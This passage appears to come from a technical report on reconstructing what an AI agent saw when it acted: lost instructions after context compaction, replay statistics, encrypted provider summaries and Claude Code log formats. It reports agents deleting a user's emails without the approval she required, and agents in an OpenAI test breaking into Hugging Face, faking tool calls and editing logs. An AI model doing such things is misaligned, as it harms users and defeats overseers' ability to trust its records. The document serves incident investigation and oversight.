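Models also often follow rules that are no longer in their context. In the test on rules from GitHub issues, Wang and colleagues gave a model each compacted context and a question with two possible answers, one of which complied with the rule. The method that deletes individual tokens kept fewer than 1% of the rules, but the model still picked the compliant answer 80% of the time, compared with 98% when Wang and colleagues added the rule after the compacted text. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the rest of the context or the model's own habits must have favoured compliance. Part of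 this may come from the agents' earlier work, which they did with the rules in front of them.

### Replaying the decision

An investigator can test whether a lost instruction caused an action by replay, which means rebuilding the effective context and running the model on it repeatedly to see how often it acts the same way. The investigator compares runs on the context as it was, without the instruction, with runs on an otherwise identical context whose summary includes it. If the model deletes files in 18 of 50 runs without the instruction and 2 of 50 runs with it, the missing instruction accounts for most of the risk. If the two rates are about equal, the cause lies elsewhere.

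Replay requires the saved effective context, the same model version and settings, and tools that can't do real damage. Adding any sentence can change what a model writes, so a third version with an unrelated sentence of similar length, such as a preference for metric units, is a useful control. The rule should go where a good summary would have put it, because placing it in the last user message, as in the inbox experiment, tests the effect of a reminder instead.

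The result also depends on the step at which the rule is restored. In the earlier shared-folder example, the harness compacted the conversation before step 8 and the agent deleted the files at step 10. By then, its context included two steps taken without the rule, which may already have contained a plan to delete the files. Restoring the rule at step 10 tests whether it could have stopped the agent from carrying out that plan, while restoring it at step 8 tests whether the agent would have formed the plan. Restoring it at step 8 better tests whether losing the rule caused the deletion, but the agent then has to work through several steps, which requires a copy of the folder as it was at step 8.

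A single run of each version proves almost nothing, because the model's replies vary from run to run. How many runs the comparison needs depends on the two rates. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs per version is roughly

$$n \approx 7.85 \cdot \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where *p*₁ is the rate of the harmful act without the rule and *p*₂ the rate with it.

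| Rate without the rule | Rate with the rule | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 8% | 29 |
| 30% | 13% | 88 |
| 5% | 1% | 282 |

The first two rows use the rates from the inbox experiment. About ten runs of each would be enough for a gap as wide as the 60% against 0% that Chen found with GLM.

If the model never deletes the files in 50 replays of the original context, the true deletion rate could still be up to about 6%, and the original session may have been one of the rare cases. An investigator needs about 300 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing an act that occurs 1% of the time. The absence of deletions can also mean that the rebuilt context lacks something the model had, such as text that the provider inserted.

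Investigators can replay one saved summary many times, because each run starts from the same text, but the replays provide evidence about only one incident. A general claim about compaction needs many different summaries, so the inbox experiment is limited more by its 20 summaries than by its 100 sessions.

If nobody saved the summary, the investigator can regenerate a batch of summaries and replay the session from each, but this gives only a probability for sessions of that kind. In the inbox experiment, 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions had lost the rule, and by the earlier arithmetic the loss accounts for the deletions in 22 of them. If Yue's agent behaved like those agents, there would be a 93% chance that her instruction was missing and a 73% chance that its absence caused the deletions. Her agent may have run on a different model, with a different mailbox and leftover instructions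 in its files, so these numbers are a starting point at best.

### What the agent's own account is worth

Yue asked the agent, which answered that it remembered the rule and had violated it. If that answer were accurate, it would contradict her explanation that the agent lost the rule in the compaction, because the agent would still have had the rule when it acted.

The agent's answer is weak evidence of whether the instruction was in its context during the deletions, because Yue's question restated the instruction. She wrote that she had asked the agent not to act until she approved, and asked whether it remembered that. She asked this after killing the processes on the host, and the model replied from a context that now included the instruction.

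The value of such a reply depends on how much more likely an agent is to give it if it had the rule than if it had lost it. Suppose an agent that had the rule would say "Yes, I remember" 95% of the time, and one that had lost it would say so 90% of the time, because the question reminds it. An investigator who thought it 50% likely that the agent had the rule would raise that to 51% on hearing the answer. The investigator can estimate the real rates by replay, putting Yue's question to the model many times with the rule in its context and many times without it, and counting the admissions.

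Details in the reply that weren't in the question are somewhat more informative. The agent mentioned that it had archived emails as well as trashed them, and that there were hundreds, so its context probably still held some record of the work. That is evidence only of what it could read when it answered. It also claimed to have written the rule into its memory file as a "hard rule", but this doesn't show that it had the rule in its context during the deletions.

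An open question, such as "What instructions do you have about this inbox?", at least doesn't tell the model the answer. It works best before any restart or further compaction, and even then it shows only what the model can report at that moment.

Text the agent wrote before anyone questioned it is better evidence. The command comments in Yue's screenshot describe clearing out everything old except a keep list, and none mentions approval. That fits an agent that had lost the rule, but an agent that still had the rule and disregarded it might have written the same comments. A message shortly before the deletions in which the agent acknowledged that it had to wait would be strong evidence against a lost instruction, unless compaction happened in between.

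## Compacted context that only the model provider can read

To replay an agent's decision, or just to see what the agent saw, an investigator needs the text that replaced the earlier conversation. Some providers now write that text on their own servers. OpenAI returns it encrypted, so the operator (the person or company running the agent) can save every byte that passed between the harness and the provider and still not know what text the model received. Anthropic's compaction service returns a readable summary.

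### How OpenAI's servers compact a conversation

Developers reach OpenAI's models through an interface called the Responses API. According to OpenAI's developer guide, automatic compaction works as follows:

1. The harness sends a request with a token threshold, 200,000 in OpenAI's example.
2. If the token count crosses the threshold while the model is working, the server compacts the conversation.
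3. The server puts an encrypted compaction item into the stream of output, removes older material from the context and lets the model continue.
4. The harness saves the item with the rest of the output and sends it back with the next request.

OpenAI describes the item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable".

The server can compact in the middle of a reply, so the model's context can change while it answers a single request. Suppose a request contains 190,000 tokens, and the model runs a web search on OpenAI's servers that takes the total past 200,000. The server compacts the conversation, and the model then calls a tool to delete some files through the harness. A saved copy of the request would contain all 190,000 tokens, but the model made that call after compaction had removed most of them from its context. The investigator can tell this only from the order of the output,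 where the compaction item comes before the deletion call.

The harness can also start a compaction itself. It can end a request with a trigger item, or send the whole conversation to the standalone endpoint, which returns a shorter version.

| | Automatic, at a threshold | Trigger item | Standalone endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable output beside the encrypted item | The model's reply, and the latest settings if they changed mid-session | None | The user's messages |
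| Tools the developer added mid-session | Saved inside the encrypted item | Gone unless the harness sends them again | Gone unless the harness sends them again |

A developer might add a tool mid-session that lets the agent ask a person for approval. After an automatic compaction, the model still has the tool, although its definition may not appear in any readable part of the next request. If the harness started the compaction, the model loses the tool unless the harness supplies it again. An investigator who found the definition early in the log could then wrongly conclude that the agent chose not to ask.

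### What stays readable

The standalone endpoint preserves the user's own words. Its reference page, OpenAI's *Compact conversation*, lists the output as all user messages followed by a single compaction item. According to documentation quoted by a developer in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, this item replaces the assistant's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning. As with Codex's local compaction, the model would therefore receive the exact words of a user's request to ask before deleting, but a rule from a policy document would survive only inside the encrypted item, if at all.

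It is less clear what the model sees after automatic compaction. OpenAI tells developers that they may drop everything before the latest compaction item, including the user's first message, to keep requests small. If the harness does so, any rule the user gave in that message can reach the model only through the item. OpenAI's guide doesn't specify whether the model still gets the old messages word for word if the harness leaves them in.

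If real compaction items use the same format as OpenAI's sample, an investigator can date a compaction from the encrypted item alone. In Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green guessed that OpenAI's encrypted reasoning uses Fernet, a published format in which each message starts with an unencrypted creation time. The sample compaction item fits that guess, because the first characters of its string decode to 5 December 2025 at 20:52:51 UTC, which matches the creation time listed for the response to the second.

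The length of the string is visible too. A string of 4,000 characters in this encoding holds at most 3,000 bytes, so it couldn't contain a 60,000-byte policy document word for word, even if the document were compressed to a quarter of its size. This assumes that the item contains the content itself, not a reference to data on OpenAI's servers, as it must when OpenAI stores nothing between requests.

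The operator can also replay the decision without reading the item, by sending it back to OpenAI. In a single informal test, a developer in the forum thread asked the model about information that had been compacted into the item and got fully accurate answers. For comparison, the investigator can replay the decision with the missing rule added after the item, but can't put the rule inside it, so this tests only whether a reminder changes the decision. Replaying also works only while OpenAI still accepts the item.

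### What decryption would produce

A decrypted item might not be plain prose. OpenAI hasn't published the format, and its descriptions suggest different possibilities. The guide calls the result of a compaction "the summary", and the sample response lists 438 output tokens for the compaction, 64 of them reasoning, which suggests that a model wrote something. But Bolin describes the item as preserving the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation, which could mean text or numerical state that corresponds to no words, like LOHA's soft tokens. After automatic compaction, the item can also contain tool declarations, which are structured data.

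Outsiders have tried to infer what the server does with the item. According to *Context Compaction Showdown* (2026), a comparison of seven coding agents, the server decrypts the item and puts a handoff prompt before the summary. Simon Zhou, who reverse-engineered the process, concluded that the hidden prompts closely match ones already known. If he is right, the item isn't the full effective context, so an investigator would also need the text that the server adds around it. OpenAI hasn't documented these prompts, but its reference page indicates that the model named in the request writes the item.

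### What Anthropic returns

Anthropic's compaction service, which is in beta, also runs on the provider's servers. By default it starts when the input exceeds 150,000 tokens, and developers can't set the threshold below 50,000. The reply begins with a compaction block containing the summary as plain text. On later requests, the server ignores everything before that block, even if the harness sends it. Anthropic publishes the default summary prompt, and a developer's own instructions replace it. An investigator with the saved requests and replies therefore has the summary the model received and the instructions that produced it. According to Anthropic's Ruby library, the block has no content if compaction fails.

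Developers can have the service pause after it writes the summary. The harness then receives a response containing only the summary and can add recent messages or standing instructions before the model continues. The harness could apply Chen's remedy at this point by reinserting the rule word for word. The response also records the summary as it was before any additions.

A provider can return a readable summary and still keep the rest of the context unreadable. When Anthropic launched Claude 4 in May 2025, by default it returned a summary of the model's reasoning and encrypted the full version, according to its *Release Notes*.

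Anthropic's clearing service reports numbers instead of text for cleared reasoning, as it does for cleared tool results. An example in Anthropic's documentation gives the number of turns whose reasoning the service cleared. According to ADK-Rust's *adk-anthropic 0.6.0*, a third-party client library, a request that clears both reasoning and tool results must list reasoning first. The operator's own history holds the full reasoning only in encrypted form.

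Reasoning can be dropped even when no clearing strategy is in use. If a session moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to an earlier model, Anthropic's server drops Fable's reasoning blocks because the earlier model can't read them. The response lists the dropped blocks if the developer has turned on a beta option. Without that list, a saved request can contain blocks that never reached the model, with no record that they were dropped.

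The LiteLLM gateway handles compaction requests differently depending on the provider. It passes them through to Anthropic's models. For most other providers, a model chosen by the operator writes the summary, and LiteLLM inserts it as a system prefix. When LiteLLM uses the Responses API, however, it leaves the compaction to OpenAI. The same setting in the same harness can therefore produce a readable summary in one session and an encrypted one in another.

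### Who can decrypt the item, and for how long

Bolin explains that when a customer has a zero-data-retention agreement, OpenAI keeps the decryption key but doesn't store the customer's data after replying. He was describing encrypted reasoning, but the same arrangement probably applies to compaction items, because they store their content in a field with the same name. If so, neither side could read a compaction item alone, since the operator would have the item and OpenAI the key.

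| Arrangement | What the operator can keep | What the provider keeps | Who can read the compacted context |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, zero data retention | The messages and the encrypted item | The key | OpenAI, if the operator supplies the item |
| OpenAI, conversation stored on its servers | Whatever the harness saved | The stored history and the key | OpenAI, while it keeps the history |
| Anthropic, zero data retention | The messages and the readable summary | Nothing after the reply | The operator |

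Which of the first two rows applies depends partly on the developer's settings. With storage off, the harness sends the whole input each time, including the item. With storage on, it can send only the new message and the previous response's identifier, so a carelessly written harness may save very little. According to a developer in the forum thread, a stored response is a chain of references to earlier ones, and deleting one of them cuts off the history before it.

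In the first and third rows, the operator may have the only copy. If the harness deleted the item, OpenAI has nothing to decrypt with its key, and if the harness deleted Anthropic's summary, Anthropic has nothing to hand over. Asking the provider to preserve its records wouldn't help in either case.

OpenAI's guide doesn't give a lifetime for the item. Green found that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted reasoning blocks from other sessions and even other accounts, and he concluded that each company probably uses one global key that it rarely changes. Bolin's mention of "a ZDR customer's decryption key" suggests a key for each customer instead. This matters for old cases because a company might delete a customer's key when the account closes, while a global key would probably outlast the account. Either way, if OpenAI destroys the key, nobody can read the item again. As of July 2026, no provider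 had described its encryption in detail, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026).

Panfilov and colleagues also showed that outsiders could recover readable text from encrypted reasoning blocks, including credentials in session logs that developers had published. They didn't test compaction items, and according to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (2026), the providers have since mitigated the weakness. Investigators shouldn't count on reading compaction items this way, but operators who publish logs should assume that the encrypted parts may contain secrets.

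### Why providers encrypt it

Panfilov and colleagues write that encrypting reasoning prevents competitors from training their own models on it, stops users from altering it to steer the model, and lets the provider hand the data to the customer instead of storing it. The same reasons plausibly apply to compaction items, which also carry reasoning forward. Bolin also gives a performance reason, writing that the newer endpoint compacts context more efficiently than Codex's earlier method, which was to ask the model for an ordinary summary that Codex could read.

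Of these reasons, the need to protect hidden reasoning best explains why the operator can't read the item. Avoiding storage explains why the item passes through the operator's machine, but the operator already has the conversation it came from, so encrypting it there does little for the operator's privacy. A digital signature on readable text would be enough to prevent alterations. Even to protect hidden reasoning, a provider can encrypt the reasoning and still return a readable summary, as Anthropic's service does.

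The protection against alteration helps an investigator, because an operator could edit a plain-text summary in its log before handing it over, but the server would reject an edited compaction item. If compaction items behave like the reasoning blocks in Green's tests, though, the server accepting an item would prove only that the provider produced it, not that it came from the session under investigation.

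Developers have objected to the loss of visibility. One developer in the forum thread called the endpoint platform lock-in and advised compacting only the oldest turns, "since you cannot observe the quality delivered". Another found that the logs in OpenAI's dashboard showed the inputs but not the compaction.

OpenAI has since encrypted more of what its agents read. Since early June 2026, Codex has encrypted the instructions that a main agent gives its subagents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*. The session history now shows an unreadable string where the task description used to be. Developers can't avoid this with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, but the smaller Luna still uses readable instructions. In a bug report on GitHub, a user asked OpenAI to store a readable copy on the developer's machine. OpenAI hasn't explained the change, and The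 Decoder considers protection against competitors and privacy about equally plausible reasons.

OpenAI could attach a readable summary to each compaction item, as it already does with reasoning. The summary would give an investigator a useful lead, but it would be a separate text from the one the model received, so a rule could appear in one and not the other. Some software may also omit the summary. Under a draft of the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for how agents report to the programs that display their work, agents should omit it if they have no unencrypted version or if showing it could reveal context the user couldn't otherwise see. An investigator couldn't tell from a missing summary which reason applied.

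### A chat that the model could no longer look up

In a consumer app, the provider also runs the harness, so the user controls even less of the record. *Why did Claude suddenly forget what had happened in a long chat?* (EshAlora, 2026) describes a thriller that the user had been playing with Claude models since 5 August 2026, in one chat of more than six thousand messages. The app compacted the chat at least six times. After the first four compactions, the model received a system note that the full conversation was in a transcript file it could read.

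After a compaction early on 29 September, Claude Opus 5.5 was missing events from a few scenes earlier and guessed one of them wrongly. The transcript file now began at that compaction. The model also tried a tool that reads past chats, but reported getting only a message that the content was redacted because a safety classifier had flagged the chat. EshAlora had to retell the important events. The app had shown a warning about a single message on 21 September, but no notice that it had flagged the whole chat.

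This is one user's account. A file listing in the user's data export shows that the transcript had been cut short, but the redaction message is known only from what two Claude models wrote, since EshAlora didn't have the tool's raw output. The cause may have been the safety flag or an app redesign that reached the user on 26 September. Another chat in the same project, which had no flag, kept its full transcript through a compaction on 28 September, but EshAlora notes that one unaffected chat isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

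The user could still export the chat, so only the model lost access to its text. Someone who read only the exported messages, including the system notes about a full transcript, could reasonably assume that the model could look up any earlier scene. Only the file listing shows that by 29 September it couldn't.

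## What today's session logs record about compaction

The user of a chat app can export only what the provider offers, but a coding agent that runs on the user's own machine stores its log there, where the user can read all of it. Claude Code's log marks each compaction with a boundary record and stores the summary as readable text. An investigator can therefore rebuild most of what the model had in its context at a later step, but several features of the format can lead them to the wrong text.

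The most detailed measurements are in the *Claude Code Adapter*, part of the documentation for a log-reading tool from Apache SkyWalking, an open-source project for monitoring software. Its developers counted records on one person's machine. One of several passes found about 2,970 files and 365,825 records, from Claude Code versions 2.1.220 to 2.1.251. A second set of logs, copied on 1 October 2026, covers versions 2.1.259 to 2.1.286. One person's habits shape the totals, but a field that is empty at every compaction on this machine is probably empty elsewhere on the same versions, though other versions may differ. Anthropic hasn't published the format, and it changed during the project, according to Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Glossary*.

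### Where Claude Code keeps a session

Claude Code keeps its session files in a folder under the user's home directory. When the harness compacts a conversation, it adds the summary to the file as a new line and leaves the original messages in place. Pearce, in *Anatomy of a Claude Code session*, calls such a file a "complete record of the working session". That is nearly right for the interaction, but the file isn't a record of what the model received at each step.

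Each subagent has its own log file, and most of these files are easy to miss. On the machine that Apache SkyWalking studied, a listing of the session's subagent folder found 107 files, while a full search found 2,910. The other 96% were in subfolders for workflows, which are scripts that can start many subagents. If a subagent carried out the deletion, an investigator needs that subagent's log. That log is also easier to use, since the 221,592 subagent records in the study contained no compaction boundary.

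An organisation that collects only Claude Code's telemetry has a less complete record. By default, the telemetry omits the text of prompts, replies and tool inputs, and it cuts other content at about 60 KB.

### The records around a compaction

Claude Code marks a compaction with a boundary record, followed by a record that contains the summary. A guide that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for a programmer's blog in February 2026 includes a sample of each. The sample boundary lists an automatic trigger and 167,219 tokens before compaction. That count fits zhanghandong's estimate of the threshold for automatic compaction in a 200,000-token window.

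Most records carry their own identifier and that of the record before them, their parent, so a program can follow the links back from the end of a session. At a boundary, the parent field is empty, and a different field, "logicalParentUuid", points to the last message before the compaction. Apache SkyWalking found this field on all 27 boundaries and on no other kind of record.

The summary's parent is the boundary, and the flag "isCompactSummary" marks the record as a summary. Claude Code stores the summary as a user record, the type it also uses for the person's own messages and for tool results, so without the flag a reader could mistake the summary for something the user wrote. Another flag in the sample, "isVisibleInTranscriptOnly", could lead a reader to think the model never received the summary, although the model worked from it.

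Advice written for other purposes can also mislead an investigator. Claude's guide recommends skipping the summaries when rebuilding a conversation, because they aren't part of the real dialogue. That suited the guide's purpose of turning sessions into a daily journal, but an investigator rebuilding the effective context has to keep the summary and skip most of the dialogue before it.

The boundary also contains a list named "preservedMessages". The name suggests that Claude Code carries these messages over word for word. If so, the list shows whether recent messages survive a compaction, which Anthropic's descriptions leave unclear. In all 26 boundaries that Apache SkyWalking checked, the last message on the list was the one that the boundary points back to.

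### Rebuilding the context at one step

The log below is invented and simplified. It uses the earlier example of the agent cleaning up a shared folder, with letters as identifiers. After line 8, the user ran a command to start the compaction.

| Line | Identifier | Parent | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | user message | Remove outdated files, and ask before deleting anything |
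| 2 | B | A | tool request | List the folder |
| 3 | C | B | tool result | The list of files |
| 4 | D | C | tool request | Read the retention policy |
| 5 | E | D | tool request, same reply | List the drafts by date |
| 6 | F | D | tool result | The retention policy |
| 7 | G | E | tool result | The drafts by date |
| 8 | H | G | model's reply | Four drafts from 2019 look outdated |
| 9 | F | D | tool result | Copy of line 6 |
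| 10 | J | none | boundary | Points back to H; preserved messages: X, H |
| 11 | K | J | summary | Task: remove outdated files. Found four old drafts. Next: delete them |
| 12 | L | K | user message | Continue |
| 13 | M | L | attachment | The retention policy, which the harness read again |
| 14 | N | M | tool request | Delete the four drafts |

To find out what the model had when it requested the deletion on line 14, an investigator can work as follows:

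1. Find the last boundary above line 14, which is J on line 10.
2. Take the summary whose parent is J. It is on line 11.
3. Look up the preserved messages. H is on line 8, but X isn't in the file.
4. Add the records between the summary and line 14, in file order. These are L and M.
5. Add the text that the harness sends around the conversation, such as the system prompt and the tool definitions.

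| Part of the effective context | Where it comes from | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool definitions | A snapshot in newer logs, or another source | In older versions, the exact text |
| Opening block with project instructions | Attachments and files on disk | The exact wording and order |
| Summary | Line 11 | Nothing |
| X | Nowhere | Everything |
| H | Line 8 | Its position, probably after the summary |
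| Request to continue | Line 12 | Nothing |
| Retention policy | Line 13 | Whether it came before or after the request to continue |

The request to ask before deleting isn't in this context because the harness didn't preserve message A, which contained the request, and the summary omits it. The investigator should still check the project instructions, which could contain a similar rule. X might also have repeated the rule, but the log can't show that.

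The parent links back from line 14 end at the boundary, so a reader who follows only those misses H. The boundary's other link leads to H, then G, E, D, C, B and finally A, which contains the request to ask first. That path works for reading the conversation, but it isn't what the model saw at line 14.

The same path also skips F, the retention policy, which the model did have before the compaction. The model requested two tools in one reply (lines 4 and 5), so the links fork at D, and the path from H runs through G and E. When Apache SkyWalking rebuilt 86,687 model calls by following parent links, 39% of them contained a tool request without its result. Reading the records in file order gave matching pairs of requests and results in 2,622 of 2,623 files with tool calls.

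File order has a different weakness, because abandoned messages stay in the file when a Claude Code user rewinds a conversation to an earlier prompt and continues from there. The copy on line 9 helps to distinguish these messages from records like F, which were in the context but off the main path. Claude Code writes second copies of such records just before a boundary. In the ten logs where Apache SkyWalking examined this, the records off the path that had no copy were in whole abandoned runs. Ten logs are a small sample, so a missing copy is a reason to check the parent links but doesn't prove that the model had lost the message.

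The investigator can check the result against token counts. Each reply in the log records how many input tokens were new, how many the provider wrote to its cache and how many it read from there. Suppose these add up to 21,400 on line 14. The investigator captures the system prompt, tool definitions and opening block from a session on the same version, and they come to 20,000 tokens. The summary, H, the policy and the request to continue come to 1,100. That leaves 300 tokens for X and any hidden reasoning. If lines 1 to 7 total 9,000 tokens, they can't all have been in the context. But the user's first message was 100 tokens and would fit, so the count can't exclude it. The evidence that it wasn't in the context is that the list of preserved messages doesn't include it.

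A reply takes up 2.09 lines on average, and in a main log each of those lines repeats the count for the whole reply. Adding up the counts from every line gave totals 2.18 times too large overall and nine times too large in the worst case.

A user can also set an environment variable that makes Claude Code save every request to disk, though this is off by default. With these saved requests, the investigator wouldn't need to reconstruct the messages. In a capture from version 2.1.260, the first request after a compaction started a new list of messages with the summary, as in the reconstruction. The request to the summariser reused the previous request up to its last prompt and added the summarising instruction to the same user message.

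### Mistakes the format invites

The invented log contains several features that Apache SkyWalking counted in real ones:

| Feature of the log | How often it occurred | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary has no parent | 27 of 27 boundaries | Treating the compaction as the start of the session |
| The summary has an earlier timestamp than its boundary | 26 of 26 boundaries | Placing the summary in the context before the compaction |
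| A preserved message exists nowhere on disk | 5 identifiers | Assuming that the file contains every message the model had |
| A record appears twice | 1,533 of 318,199 identifiers | Counting one action as two |
| A user's message exists only as an attachment | A third of the messages people typed | Concluding that the user gave no instruction |

The timestamps differ by only 1 to 1,097 milliseconds, but sorting by them can put the records in the wrong order. If a program sorts the invented log by time and then splits it at the boundary, it groups the summary with the old conversation. The context after the compaction then appears to begin with the user's request to continue, with nothing before it to explain why the agent decided to delete four drafts.

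Both copies of a repeated record have the same timestamp and message, so only their order in the file shows which came first. The first copy is better because in 314 of the 1,533 pairs, the second lacks the command output that Claude Code stores beside the message. A program that lets later records overwrite earlier ones would discard that output.

Messages that exist only as attachments are ones the user typed while the agent was working. In the inbox case, while Yue's agent was running commands, she sent it three messages telling it to stop. If she had been using Claude Code, a program that read only ordinary user messages could have missed all three. Some queued messages are automatic notices, not messages from the user. Of 1,558 queued records in one pass, people had typed 960 and the rest were automatic notices. A separate field distinguishes the two.

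Searching for the text "compact_boundary" is also unreliable, because that text appeared far more often inside messages than in real boundary records. This is to be expected on the machine of someone who works on log software, but it could happen in any session where the agent has read about the format. A search has to check the record's type.

A session can span several files or software versions. Claude's guide reports that 62 of 825 files continued an earlier session, and that these files began with copies of the earlier session's records under its old identifier. In the later versions that Apache SkyWalking studied, resuming a session added records to the same file. One such file had a gap of 659 hours, about 27 days, in which the software changed from version 2.1.220 to 2.1.251. Because the version can change within a file, an investigator should use the version number stored with each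 message. The "/clear" command starts a new file with no link to the old one.

### Extra text and missing text

Some text in the log never reached the model. Claude Code logs the message containing each tool result and, in main logs, usually a second, more detailed copy of the result. When a command's output was very long, the message held a shortened version. Among 516 results where the output had overflowed into a separate file, the second copy was about 28 KB longer wherever the harness had cut the message. If a build printed a warning in those 28 KB, an investigator would find it in the log even though the model never received it. An investigator can tell what the model received from the result inside the message.

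A text search of the log can also match text the agent may not have seen. When the agent edits a file in the main session, Claude Code stores the file's original contents with the result, so the log can contain a sentence from that file even if the agent had read only another part of it. An investigator who finds a rule this way still needs to find a tool result that delivered it to the agent.

The model produces reasoning that the logs almost never record. Of 2,604 files with reasoning blocks, 2,603 contained no reasoning text, because Claude Code asks the provider not to return it. Those blocks keep a signature, which the provider checks when the harness sends the block back. The other file came from a subagent on Claude Haiku 4.5 and had 31 short readable blocks. Capturing the requests doesn't recover the missing text, since Claude Code removed it there as well in version 2.1.245.

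Zechner found in 2025 that the logs lacked the system prompt and the tool definitions, and this was still true of records up to version 2.1.252. From version 2.1.259, the logs contain snapshots of the system prompt, and 42 of 44 sessions had at least one. Half of the 736 snapshots also included tool definitions. All these sessions came from the VS Code extension, so it isn't known whether the command-line version writes snapshots too.

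Even the newer logs lack the exact request. In the requests that Apache SkyWalking captured, the first user message began with an 8,338-character block containing the project instructions, the user's email address and the date. The log doesn't record the block as sent, although attachments preserve most of its contents. The block can reach about 40 KB in projects with an instruction file. That was about 0.3% of one long 12-million-character session, but it is a much larger share of a single context after a compaction. At four characters per token, 40 KB is about 10,000 tokens, several times the length of a typical summary.

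The order of the messages can also be impossible to recover from the log. Claude Code placed attachments before the user's prompt as separate blocks in some requests and merged them into one system message after the prompt in others, depending on a beta option that the log doesn't record. This is why the investigator reading the invented log can't tell whether the model read the retention policy before or after the request to continue. The order hardly matters for most questions, but it could if two instructions conflict.

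The list of tools may also change during a session. In one case it grew from 96 to 116 tools between consecutive calls, and the log recorded the change only in an attachment. An investigator checking whether the agent had a tool for asking the user questions should look for these attachments instead of relying on the list from the start of the session.

### Logs that no longer exist

Claude Code deletes old session logs. On the machine that Apache SkyWalking studied, the user's prompt history listed 345 sessions, and the logs for 330 of them (96%) were gone. This figure covers only sessions in the prompt history. The machine held about 60 main logs, so many surviving sessions were apparently not listed. Deletion can also be partial. In 12 of 41 session folders, the main log was gone but the subagents' logs remained, which preserved a record of the delegated work but not the conversation that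 led to it.

Anthropic's documented default is to delete logs after 30 days. Pearce found that 45% of the 556 session files on his machine were older than that and couldn't explain why. An investigator therefore can't tell from a log's age alone whether it still exists. Pearce set the retention period to 3,650 days to keep his own logs.

Copying the log early also protects it from later changes. Resuming a session adds new records to the file, and an agent with access to the user's home directory could in principle edit it. The copy should include the subagents' folders and the project's notes, which Claude Code stores separately.

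### Inspect's full history

The testing framework Inspect keeps the agent's full message history when it compacts, but UK AISI's guide doesn't specify how the log marks a compaction. How much an investigator can recover from the history depends on which strategy the developer chose:

| Strategy | What the model gets afterwards | Recoverable from the full history? |
|---|---|---|
| Trim | System messages, input messages and the newest part of the conversation | Yes, by applying the rule again |
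| Edit | The conversation without old reasoning and tool results | Yes, by applying the rule again |
| Summary | A summary in place of the conversation | No, unless someone saved the summary |
| Native, with an OpenAI model | OpenAI's encrypted item | No, and only OpenAI can decrypt the item |
| Native, with an Anthropic model | A readable summary from Anthropic's server | No, unless someone saved the summary |

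The two "yes" entries assume that the investigator knows the settings, the version and the token counts, and that Inspect didn't clear any of the model's saved notes from its input.

Inspect's recommended default tries the provider's own compaction first and uses an ordinary summary if the provider doesn't offer it. In February 2026, provider compaction was available for OpenAI models on the Responses API and for Claude 4.6. Two tests with identical settings could therefore leave an encrypted item in the log for one model and a readable summary for another. The models' notes could also differ, because by default Inspect warns the model to save its work before an ordinary summary but not before provider compaction. A Codex log may also record compaction only as an encrypted item.

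### What investigators could read after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they used about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning, which Claude Code's logs almost never contain.

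Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Unless the models had windows far larger than one million tokens, the harness must have shortened the agents' contexts. METR doesn't mention compaction, so its report doesn't show whether an agent still had its original instructions word for word when it joined the attack. METR ran its automated searches over each "context window" in the dataset, but doesn't say whether these were the agents' own windows or chunks sized to fit the model doing the search.

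The investigators also had to establish whether they had the right transcripts. OpenAI first provided about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later found that these accounted for roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI added a broader set, selected by searching for the name of the message board the agents had used to communicate. METR tested the larger set by looking for the actions that had posted 100 of the board's messages, and found the action for 93 of them.

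The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated the action times from moments when an agent had seen the time, for example by running a command that prints the date. In about 139,000 tests against known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. An error that large could mislead an investigator about whether an agent read a warning before or after it acted.

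Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because of container resets, which returned the environment to an earlier state. A reset erased the recent part of both the transcript and the agent's memory, but the messages the agent had posted stayed on the board. One agent noticed messages of its own that it didn't remember sending. In this case the log and the agent's context agreed, but neither contained everything the agent had done.

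Agents faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts. An agent could make it look as if it had run one command while a hidden process ran another. The transcript still accurately recorded the output that the model received, but not what happened on the machine. The faked calls that METR found were small, obvious tests, but METR couldn't rule out more careful ones. Some agents also edited log files inside their containers. This didn't affect the transcripts, because OpenAI recorded those by a different mechanism.

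METR couldn't replay most of the agents' decisions because about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident.

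## What to log so that each decision's context can be recovered

Few of the logs described so far are kept for investigators. Claude Code keeps its session files mainly so that users can resume sessions, and most telemetry helps developers find errors and control costs. An operator who expects to explain an agent's actions needs records that are enough, on their own, for someone who didn't run the agent to rebuild the effective context of any step and show that the rebuilt text is correct.

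Recovering context "from the records alone" rules out fallbacks such as rerunning the summariser, asking the agent, reading the current copy of a memory file, or borrowing the system prompt from another session on the same version. These methods produce plausible text, but they don't show that the model received it. Proof has to come from evidence separate from the reconstruction, such as a token count from the provider or a fingerprint that the harness computed when it sent the request.

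The operator can meet the requirement in full only for text that passes through its own software. If *R* is the request that the harness sends at step *t*, and *g* stands for whatever the provider then adds, removes or rewrites, the effective context is

$$E_t = g_t(R_t)$$

The operator can record *R* exactly, but it knows *g* only through the provider's reports and documentation. For example, if the request contains an encrypted compaction item, only OpenAI could fully reconstruct the context.

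### Saving every request

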